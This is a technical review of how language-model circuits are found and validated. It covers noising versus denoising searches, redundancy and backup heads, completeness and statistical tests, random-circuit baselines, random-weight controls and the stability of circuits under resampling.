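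In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three ways edges into a node can combine: AND and OR, named after the logic gates, and ADDER. The table gives a toy version of each and an example they measured in GPT-2 small. The measured values are the receiving node's effect on the model's output, in KL divergence.

| Structure | Toy output | Toy: two, one or no clean edges | GPT-2 small: two, one or no clean edges |
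|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.02–0.04, 0 |
| OR | min(a + b, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.28, 0.27, 0 |
| ADDER | a + b | 2, 1, 0 | 0.65, 0.32–0.36, 0 |

The edges a search finds depend on the direction of patching. In a toy example, a node has two incoming edges. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run, so patching one edge takes the node from two clean edges to one. This changes the output of an AND structure from 1 to 0 but leaves an OR structure at 1. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run, so patching one edge takes the node from no clean edges to one. This changes the output of the OR structure from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND structure at 0. Patching in either direction changes the output of an ADDER.

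Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND structure with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising either the head or the embedding of "Peace" breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising either one doesn't restore "Prize", because the other word is still missing. Only denoising the neuron does, so a researcher who relied on denoising would conclude that the neuron is the whole circuit.

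Most automated searches use noising, so they tend to find complete AND structures and incomplete OR structures. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with three methods on a one-layer toy transformer that has two attention heads in an OR structure:

- EAP found neither head. It estimates the effect of each edge with all the others intact, and that effect is zero.
- ACDC found one head. The first deletion had no effect and became permanent, after which the second head was essential. Which head survived depended on the search order.
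- Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over the edges, also kept one head. The circuit needs only one, and the training objective rewards leaving out the other.

ACDC and Edge Pruning return circuits that are faithful and small because they drop alternative routes. A compact sufficient circuit should leave these out, but it then doesn't show that the model has a second route.

Chen and colleagues tested plain EAP here, not EAP-IG, which should do better on this example. With five steps, EAP-IG finds an average slope of 0.4, as in the earlier min(z, 1) example, so it gives each edge a score of −0.4. The true single-edge effect is zero, so this estimate is wrong, but it is more useful than zero for identifying which edges matter. This may be one reason why EAP-IG can find more faithful circuits than EAP even though its errors are not consistently smaller.

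Redundancy also complicates minimality. If a circuit contains both edges of an OR structure, removing either one changes nothing, so both look superfluous. Wang and colleagues therefore call a head necessary if its removal matters after some other part of the circuit has gone. By that standard, every head in their IOI circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference. (Shi and colleagues later developed a statistical test of minimality.)

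### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues propose scoring each edge by noising and by denoising, then adding the two scores. For EAP, this means adding a gradient estimate from the clean prompt to one from the corrupted prompt. This is very similar to Hanna and colleagues' simplified version of EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at those two prompts. The combined search takes at most about twice as long as the original.

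To check for missed routes, Chen and colleagues removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and measured how often the model still solved IOI. Lower accuracy means that fewer alternatives remained:

| Method | 200 edges removed: noising only | 200 edges removed: both directions | 5,000 edges removed: noising only | 5,000 edges removed: both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 68% | 46% | 29% | 9% |
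| ACDC | 65% | 60% | 26% | 21% |
| Edge Pruning | 59% | 56% | 21% | 11% |

EAP improved most at both sizes, as expected if it had been missing both edges of many OR structures. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the originals for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and more faithful for EAP. Searching by denoising alone gave much less faithful circuits.

Chen and colleagues also use the two searches to label edges. They count an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabeled AND. They reduce this problem by giving the two circuits the same number of edges, but an edge near the cutoff can still get the wrong label. They also acknowledge that other structures, such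 as XOR, may exist.

The labels seem to reflect real structure in the IOI circuit. With ACDC, OR structures almost always combined edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one of the heads that steer attention away from "John". AND structures usually combined edges from heads with different functions. This makes sense because heads can replace each other when they do the same job, but often can't when their jobs differ.

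### Backup heads

In the OR toy, both inputs are active from the start, but sometimes a component takes over only after another has failed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the IOI circuit to stop working.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that had taken over and selected the eight with the largest direct effect on the output, which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the repeated name. They suspect that the model can compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

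Self-repair of this kind makes important components look weak. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of the "Hydra effect" in which other components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and backups replace 70% of that, ablating the head lowers the difference by only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an effect of this size is usually still visible. In a circuit limited to 100 edges, though, it could easily fall below the cutoff.

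Whether a complete circuit should include the backups depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. Backups play little part in the behaviour until something else fails, so a researcher who wants to know what the model does on ordinary prompts could reasonably leave them out, but one who wants to disable the behaviour has to include them. Wang and colleagues include them in their circuit. Their completeness test requires this because it compares the circuit with the model after removing the same parts from both.

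*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that the many IOI circuits it finds are not backups, since they are all present and active during normal operation. But the evidence for each circuit is that it works when everything else is removed, the condition under which backup heads take over. Showing that a circuit is active in the intact model requires measuring its contribution there.

### Parts that work against the answer

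Small circuits also tend to leave out components that lower the score. The IOI circuit has two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, so that it is less confident when it is wrong.

Leaving out components that oppose the model's answer can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose the components that favour "Mary" add 6 to the logit difference and the components that oppose it subtract 2.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with supporting components worth 3.5 and no opposing ones matches the model's logit difference exactly, even though it lacks over 40% of the support and all of the opposition. Heimersheim and Nanda call judging circuits with opposing components an unsolved problem.

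Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a naive version that left out the backup and negative name movers. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is better, even though it has fewer of the known parts.

Changing the metric helps only a little in finding negative heads. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC never recovered the negative heads on IOI when it optimised the logit difference, and that with KL divergence it recovered them only at very low thresholds, which produce large circuits. A circuit of a few dozen edges is therefore likely to omit the negative heads unless the search ranks opposing edges as highly as supporting ones.

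### Damaging the circuit and the model in the same way

Wang and colleagues' completeness test can expose all of these omissions in principle. If a circuit C contains everything relevant, then removing some part K from it should have the same effect as removing K from the whole model M. With F for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score for K is

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

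and it should be small for every possible K in the circuit.

If the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, no information from the prompt reaches the output of the three-edge chain, so the chain can only guess. The full model is still right 99.8% of the time without that edge.

The difficulty lies in checking every K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and one of 200 edges has more than 10^60. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K for their IOI circuit:

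- Random subsets gave small scores.
- Whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, also gave small scores.
- A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

The naive circuit did badly on the tests with random subsets and whole classes of heads, so these easier tests can reveal that a circuit lacks backups. Under the greedy search, the naive and full circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. By this strictest version of the test, even the full circuit, which was worked out by hand and includes backups and negative heads, is far from complete. The subsets that the greedy search found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

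Random sampling is also noisy. Chen and colleagues applied the test to ACDC circuits from five runs. With five random subsets per circuit, the average score was 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6. With 30 subsets, the standard deviation was still 0.6. More samples would make the average steadier, but completeness depends on the worst subset, whose score may be far from the average.

### Running the model without the circuit

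Yu et al. and Chen et al. use a test that takes much less compute. They remove the entire circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

This amounts to running Wang and colleagues' test on a single subset, where K is the whole circuit. Chen and colleagues report a much lower standard deviation for it, 0.13 on the ACDC circuits. The deviation is lower because there is no sampling, but the test also checks much less.

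If the complement scores high, the model must have routes to the answer outside the circuit. GPT-2 small, for example, still solved 68% of IOI prompts without a 200-edge EAP circuit. A low score is far less informative, because removing a circuit can break the model even when the circuit doesn't explain it. The 157 edges into the output of GPT-2 small would pass this test perfectly, since no information specific to the clean prompt could reach the output without them. Removing one edge of an AND structure disables all of it, so a circuit can also pass while lacking the other edges. The three-edge chain passes too, if 31% counts as a low score for the complement.

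In Yu and colleagues' results for ACDC on IOI, the circuit's complement preferred the right name 50.6% of the time, which is what one would hope for if the circuit were complete. But the circuit itself preferred it only 51.6% of the time. Since neither could do the task under zero ablation, the complement's failure was no evidence that the circuit contained the mechanism.

### Small circuits for single questions

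*Query Circuits* applies the complement test to circuits that explain a model's response to one prompt. Most of its experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose graph has 386,713 edges, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge.

EAP-IG did poorly on single questions, so the researchers added a selection step. They had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question and ran EAP-IG on the original and all the paraphrases. They then tested the ten resulting circuits on the original question and kept the most faithful one. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the graph, these circuits recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. (Keeping the best of ten also favours lucky circuits.)

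What such a circuit explains depends on the corrupted prompt, as it does for IOI. Here the corrupted prompt keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit therefore covers how the model relates the question to the options, but not how it detects a multiple-choice format or why it answers with a letter. MIB's corrupted prompts instead change the option labels, for example from letters to numbers. According to *Query Circuits*, this yields circuits that mostly match labels and contain little of the reasoning about the question.

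The 60% comes from a score called normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min( |model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1 )

The three terms are the model's logit difference on the original question, the circuit's logit difference, and the model's logit difference on the corrupted question. If these are 3, 1.8 and 0, NDF is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6. The score always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it more stable than ordinary faithfulness on single questions, where the denominator is often tiny.

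When the researchers removed the circuits and ran the complements, NDF was uniformly low. They take this as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But NDF was low for every search method, including those whose circuits were themselves unfaithful. Their explanation is that neither the circuit nor the complement has to be a working combination of edges. That is reasonable, but it means the test cannot distinguish faithful circuits from unfaithful ones.

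NDF makes a low score even harder to interpret, because an answer that is too strong can score as low as no answer. In the example above, a complement scores 0 if its logit difference is 0, which means it has lost the behaviour, but also if its logit difference is 7, which means it favours the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model does. The second case could easily happen if the circuit contained many of the edges that work against the answer.

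Useless circuits also score above 0 on multiple-choice questions. Complements and randomly chosen circuits both scored about 0.1 to 0.2, since even a useless circuit sometimes comes close to the model's logit difference. This makes an NDF of 0.6 less impressive. The complement results would be easier to judge if they included the raw logit difference after removing the circuit and the result of removing the same number of random edges.

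## Could chance or the search have produced the circuit?

A faithfulness of 0.85 is impressive only if most other circuits of the same size score much lower. Researchers can test this against a null hypothesis, which is usually the explanation they hope to rule out, such as "this circuit is no better than a random one". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value falls below a limit chosen in advance, usually 0.05, researchers reject the null hypothesis.

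Shi and colleagues designed five tests of this kind. Three check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal circuit, and two compare it with random circuits.

### Three strict tests

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject it. (The caption of the paper's results table has this the wrong way round.)

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model. If Δ is the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

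−ε < P(Δ > 0) − ½ < ε

The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats the model on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1, so any share between 40% and 60% counts as about half. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share and one half, and rejecting the null hypothesis means that either the circuit or the model does systematically better. The size of the differences doesn't affect the result, so a circuit would pass if it were far too strong on half of the prompts and far too weak on the rest, but would fail if it always fell short by a negligible amount.

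The independence test removes the circuit and scores what is left, the complement, on each prompt. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the complement's score on a prompt should not help predict the full model's score on it. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the model's scores among the prompts many times and counts how often this produces a stronger relationship than the real data have. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the complement still contains information about the task. Passing the test does not prove that the complement fails at the task, because a complement with the same high score on every prompt would also be independent of the model.

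The minimality test looks for superfluous edges. It needs to know how much the score changes when an irrelevant edge disappears, so it creates some irrelevant edges:

1. Add a random path from the input to the output, with at least one new edge, to the circuit.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record the average change in the task score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with other random paths.
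4. Remove one of the circuit's own edges and compare the change with those from step 2.

The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's edge matters more than removing a random edge in at least 90% of comparisons. Rejecting it marks the edge as unnecessary, and one unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail. Testing many edges makes false alarms more likely, so Shi and colleagues divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of edges they test. For a circuit of 963 edges, the threshold is about 0.00005. Like other tests that remove one edge at a time, this test would mark both edges of an OR structure as unnecessary.

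All three tests are easier to pass with less data. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 20% of prompts. With 10 prompts, the equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.18 and the circuit passes, but with 100 prompts the p-value is far below 0.001 and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. One of their data sets has only 40 text sequences and another has only six.

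### Two comparisons with random circuits

In Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. They measure faithfulness here by the squared difference between the circuit's and the model's task scores. They build each random circuit by following random paths from input to output until it has the required number of edges. The test statistic is the number of random circuits, out of 100, that are less faithful than the candidate.

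Suppose it beats all 100. If its true chance of beating a random circuit were only 0.9, it would win every comparison with probability

p = 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

so the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. The circuit could even lose four comparisons and still pass, since 96 wins give a p-value of 0.024. With 95 wins, the p-value is 0.058. Rejection supports the claim that the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits, but a score of 0.02 would do that if all the others scored 0.01. A claim to beat 99.9% of them would take about 3,000 wins in a row.

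The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage at most 90% of the time. Rejecting it means that the circuit's edges matter more to the model than a typical random selection. The researcher can draw the random circuits from the edges outside the circuit or from the whole model. Drawing from the whole model usually makes the test harder to pass, because the random circuits can then include some of the circuit's own edges.

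### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits from Tracr-compiled models and four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated text in a two-layer transformer.

| Circuit | Edges | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | 5 | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
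| Tracr, reversing a sequence | 11 | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 6 | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 24 | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | 963 | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 235 | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr circuits perform identically to their models, so neither ever outperforms the other. All four circuits from trained models usually do worse than their models. For IOI, this fits the score of 0.644 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the human-found circuit under patching.

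The Docstring circuit's minimality result is doubtful. The main results list the circuit as passing, but according to an appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and fewer than half of Docstring's edges differed significantly from random ones.

Shi and colleagues tested how much the circuits could shrink by removing edges in order, starting with those that mattered least. The Greater-Than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about 50% of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. As far as this test shows, a description of the Greater-Than circuit could therefore omit more than a hundred edges. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, which may be due to the heads that work against the answer.

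All four circuits were much more faithful than random ones. The induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which contained 3% and 0.7% of GPT-2 small's edges, were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the edges.

Shi and colleagues also use the larger random circuits to check how special a candidate is. If the candidate is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it contains the whole candidate. The induction circuit came close to this pattern. The Docstring circuit has four times as many edges, so random circuits contain it less often. They still matched its faithfulness about as often as they matched the induction circuit's, so some must have done so without containing the whole Docstring circuit.

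In the removal test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random parts of its complement. This still held for every circuit except Docstring when the random circuits came from the whole model. But with patching, though not with zero ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. Patching only the circuit mixes clean and corrupted values, which can apparently push the score further from normal than a fully corrupted run does. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

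### Why random edges are easy to beat

Many papers compare the circuit with the same number of edges drawn at random from the whole graph, which is a simpler baseline than random paths. This is a very weak test for a very small circuit, because the random edges rarely connect the input to the output.

GPT-2 small has about 5.7 trillion sets of three edges. Only 90,786 of them, about one in 63 million, form a chain from the input through two components to the output. With 200 random edges, the expected number of complete paths of any length is about 0.07, so more than nine in ten such sets contain none. Without a path, no information specific to the clean prompt can reach the output, and the faithfulness is exactly 0. Almost any connected circuit that does something useful would therefore score higher than a typical random set of edges.

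Adding edges solves the connection problem but does not make random circuits faithful. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for circuits behind anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt shifts a model's answer. They used two Qwen and two Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges had a faithfulness between 0.41 and 1.07, while random sets of the same size scored between −0.009 and 0.000.

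Owusu and colleagues also report the area under the faithfulness curve. For random edges, it was between 0.250 and 0.265 in seven of eight cases. That corresponds to the CMD of about 0.75 for random scores in MIB, so these circuits were also almost useless, even at half the size of the model. A working computation needs a particular set of edges, and a random half of the graph probably lacks at least one of them. For the same reason, beating random circuits with 90% of the edges is less impressive than it sounds.

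Other studies find the same gap. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which studies whether models expect a living or a non-living noun, circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random edges. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the random baseline scored near zero in all 25 combinations of model and task, including those where the discovered circuit also failed.

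Random edge sets are too weak a baseline to separate good circuits from better ones. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat all 100 random edge sets of their own size, so each would get the p-value of 0.00003 calculated above, even though the circuits differ from one another.

### Harder comparisons

Using random connected paths, as in the sufficiency test, at least ensures that every comparison circuit has a route to the output. For chains of three edges, sampling is unnecessary because it is feasible to test all 90,786 of them in GPT-2 small on a set of prompts. This would give the exact rank of any reported chain. If a thousand other chains did equally well, the reported one would deserve little attention.

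Shuffled scores are a better match for edge attribution. The researcher randomly reassigns the EAP-IG scores among the edges, then runs the usual selection and pruning. The resulting circuits share whatever advantages the selection procedure gives to any set of scores, such as a guaranteed connection to the output. A stricter version shuffles only among edges of the same kind that lead into the same layer. If the original circuit still wins, its success is not just a matter of choosing the right depth or favouring MLPs over attention heads. (For the same reason, the random removals in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* match the number of heads and MLPs.)

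An even stricter test compares the circuit with edges that narrowly missed selection. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compares the top 20 edges with the most damaging of 100 sets of 20 edges drawn from ranks 21 to 200. Every edge in those sets already has a high score, so if the top 20 did more damage, that would show that the exact ranking near the top matters.

### Trillions of candidates

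Even with a hard baseline, these tests are unfair if the candidate circuit was chosen by a search as the best of many, because the random circuits are drawn without any such selection.

If every three-edge set in GPT-2 small produced "Mary" or "John" at random, each set would have about a one in ten million chance of getting at least 43 of 50 prompts right (86%). With 5.7 trillion sets, roughly 600,000 would reach that score. On another 50 prompts, each of these should get about 25 right. The outputs of real edge sets are not independent random guesses, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a circuit chosen for its score needs testing on new prompts. Using more prompts in the search also helps. With 1,000 prompts, the chance that even one of the 5.7 trillion sets would reach 86% by guessing is negligible.

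No method tries every possible set of edges. Edge attribution ranks the edges once and then builds a circuit, so it has much less chance of benefiting from luck than a search that scores many complete circuits. But a researcher who tries several versions of the method is also searching. Five circuit sizes, three metrics, two ablations and two selection rules give 60 candidates. If each had a 5% chance of passing some test by luck, and the chances were independent, at least one would pass about 95% of the time. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse their tests this way.

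The remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets before starting: one to score the edges, one to choose the size and settings, and one to evaluate the finished circuit a single time. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses 500 prompt pairs for discovery and the rest for evaluation.

The split between discovery and evaluation prompts also matters. The animacy prompts all have the form "The [noun] was [verb] by the", and the dataset combines each noun with every suitable pair of verbs. A prompt pair in the evaluation set can therefore be a new combination of a noun and two verbs that all appeared during discovery. Reserving some nouns and verbs for evaluation only would be a stronger test.

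Testing a circuit on new prompts guards against a chance result, but not against a shortcut that works on the whole task. If the three-edge IOI chain works by counting names, it will still score about 87% on new prompts from the same templates, however many are used.

### Models with random weights

A more thorough correction for the search is to repeat all of it on a model that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods need this kind of check, and proposes running them on copies of the network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

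The researcher applies the method to the trained model and to B random models and records how well each explanation fits. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 1/101, or 0.0099.

Beating all 100 opponents therefore gives a p-value of 0.0099 in this test and 0.00003 in the sufficiency test. The smaller p-value is not stronger evidence, because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The first is the probability that the trained model would come first if it were just another random model, and the second is the probability that a circuit would win all 100 comparisons if it had a 90% chance of winning each one.

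The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concern probes, not circuits. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from a model's activations. There were three tests, each with 100 random models:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT.
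- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random models, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
- For the locations of places, the random models kept the trained token embeddings of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, probes could still explain about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that.

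The probes on random models succeed because the words carry much of the information, and random layers do not destroy it. Comparing a probe's accuracy with guessing therefore credits the model with information that was already in its input.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses the same kind of control for features, which are readable patterns in a model's activations. The method found none of 175 features in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but it found 11 in untrained Mistral 7B. The control used one random seed, and with a single random model the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, so it is useful as a sanity check but cannot support a claim of statistical significance.

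The control is harder to apply to circuits. A GPT-2 small with random weights cannot do IOI, so its logit difference is close to zero on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness divides by the gap between these two logit differences, which makes the score unstable. KL divergence avoids this division, but a small divergence is easy to achieve if the model's predictions hardly change between prompts. The researcher would have to measure the divergence relative to that of an empty circuit and check that the result does not depend on a tiny denominator.

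A high score on a random model would also need careful interpretation, because a few edges might really account for most of the difference between two prompts. The circuit would then correctly describe a meaningless computation. Comparing the trained and random models can show whether training made the behaviour easier to capture with a few edges. Researchers can use milder controls to test narrower questions, for example by randomising only one block of layers or using a checkpoint from early in training, before the model learned the task.

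### When an agent earns rewards for faithfulness

A search that directly optimises the score has the greatest opportunity to exploit it. *MechRL* trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, starting from the 3,000 that EAP-IG ranks highest. The agent's reward at each step is the change in

Φ = (1 − k/3,000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is the faithfulness and τ is the target. Going from 3,000 edges to 600 earns 0.8, while falling 0.1 short of the target costs 0.5. Any set of edges that reaches the target earns the same reward as any other set of that size, whether or not the model normally uses it.

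*MechRL* includes three checks for circuits that merely exploit the agent's reward. The first two measure the faithfulness of the model without the circuit and the faithfulness of a random circuit of equal size, both of which should be near zero. The third counts how many components from published circuits the new circuit contains. On seven behaviours that the agent had not seen in training, faithfulness without the circuit was between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits scored 0.00. For the six behaviours with published components, the agent's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components.

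We would expect almost any random set of edges to score zero, so the zeros for random circuits add little evidence. The recovery of 42 out of 44 looks more convincing, but it also needs a baseline. These circuits have between 480 and 1,175 edges, and each head in GPT-2 small has more than 400 edges into or out of it, so even 480 edges chosen at random would touch over 99% of the heads. The agent's edges are probably concentrated on far fewer heads, and if so, the recovery is evidence for the circuits. Counting the heads in each circuit would show whether this is the case.

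On nine of ten behaviours, the agent's circuit was at least as faithful as the same number of edges ranked highest by EAP-IG. Between 30% and 50% of the agent's edges ranked too low to be in that top set, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, so the agent evidently did more than copy the ranking. However, it did not find the smallest circuits. For IOI, it kept 1,123 edges, while ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.90 with 211.

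The comparison still favours the agent, which could measure faithfulness after every cut and submitted the best of sixteen attempts, while the ranked circuits were built without such feedback. Each behaviour has only twenty pairs of prompts, too few to hold many back for testing, so a circuit tuned to the quirks of those pairs could pass all three checks. Because the prompts come from templates, generating a few hundred new pairs and scoring the finished circuits on them would take very little work.

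## Would other prompts or another run give the same circuit?

Testing a finished circuit on new prompts shows whether it still works. A harder test is to repeat the search on new prompts and see whether it returns the same circuit. EAP and EAP-IG have no random step, so a second run with the same prompts and settings should return the same edges. The circuit can change if the researcher samples different prompts, rewords the existing ones or changes a setting.

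### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. Patching an edge e has some effect S on each pair of clean prompt x and corrupted prompt x′. The researcher wants the average effect over all the prompts that belong to the task:

μ(e) = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

In practice, the researcher averages each edge's attribution score over a sample of prompts and keeps the highest-ranked edges. Small errors in these averages can change which edges are kept.

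Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, either A or B. Their true average effects are 0.50 and 0.49, and both effects vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 prompts, B has the higher sample average in about 39% of samples. With 1,000 prompts this falls to 19%, and with 10,000 to 0.2%. Picking B does little harm to faithfulness, since the two effects are almost equal, but it gives a different circuit. Greedy search can make the circuits differ further, because if A and B come from different nodes, the choice between them also affects which edges are available next.

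The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 180 have an overlap of 180/220, or 0.82. If they share 100, the overlap is 0.33.

### Effects vary from prompt to prompt

To see how much of the variation comes from the model itself, Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

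The exact effects vary because an edge can matter a lot in one sentence and little in another, not because of measurement error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the mean, which is enough to separate strong edges from weak ones but not to rank near ties. More prompts do not correct errors that EAP makes in the same direction every time.

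### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues then tested how much whole circuits change. They used the bootstrap to make 100 datasets, each the same size as the original and drawn at random from its prompts, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

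| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
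| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% |

The average overlap under the bootstrap is 0.56. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 72% of their edges.

Many of these circuits were tiny, and several were bad. In a separate test of settings, EAP-IG's usual configuration gave an IOI circuit of only seven edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Replacing just two of seven edges lowers the overlap to 0.56. A search that fails to find a working circuit is also likely to fail in different ways on different samples. The low Llama figures are therefore weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit of several hundred edges would be. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb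 agreement is just as uninformative, because that circuit seems to consist of a single edge.

For IOI on Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rises from 0.39 with bootstrap samples to 0.86 with new datasets, and the circuit error falls from 66% to 15%. This is odd, because two new datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples if they are the same size and come from the same distribution. Something else probably changed as well, perhaps the number of prompts or their difficulty. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

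They propose reporting the average overlap over at least 100 bootstrap samples, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. A researcher should also report the circuit's size, because the single-edge circuit passes easily and large circuits overlap partly by chance. Two circuits that each contain a random half of the graph have an overlap of about 0.33.

### Other settings, other edges

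Changing the settings while keeping the prompts can also replace most of a small circuit. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations that differed in the scoring method, the kind of ablation, and whether they combined scores across prompts by sum or by median. For Greater-Than, one configuration gave 28 edges and another gave 10, and the overlap of 0.086 means that they had three edges in common. Their circuit errors were almost identical, at 19% and 20%. (Whether several different circuits can be equally good is a question of its own.)

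The circuit also depends on the corrupted prompt. When Méloux and colleagues created this prompt by adding random noise to the clean prompt's token embeddings, the circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate strength.

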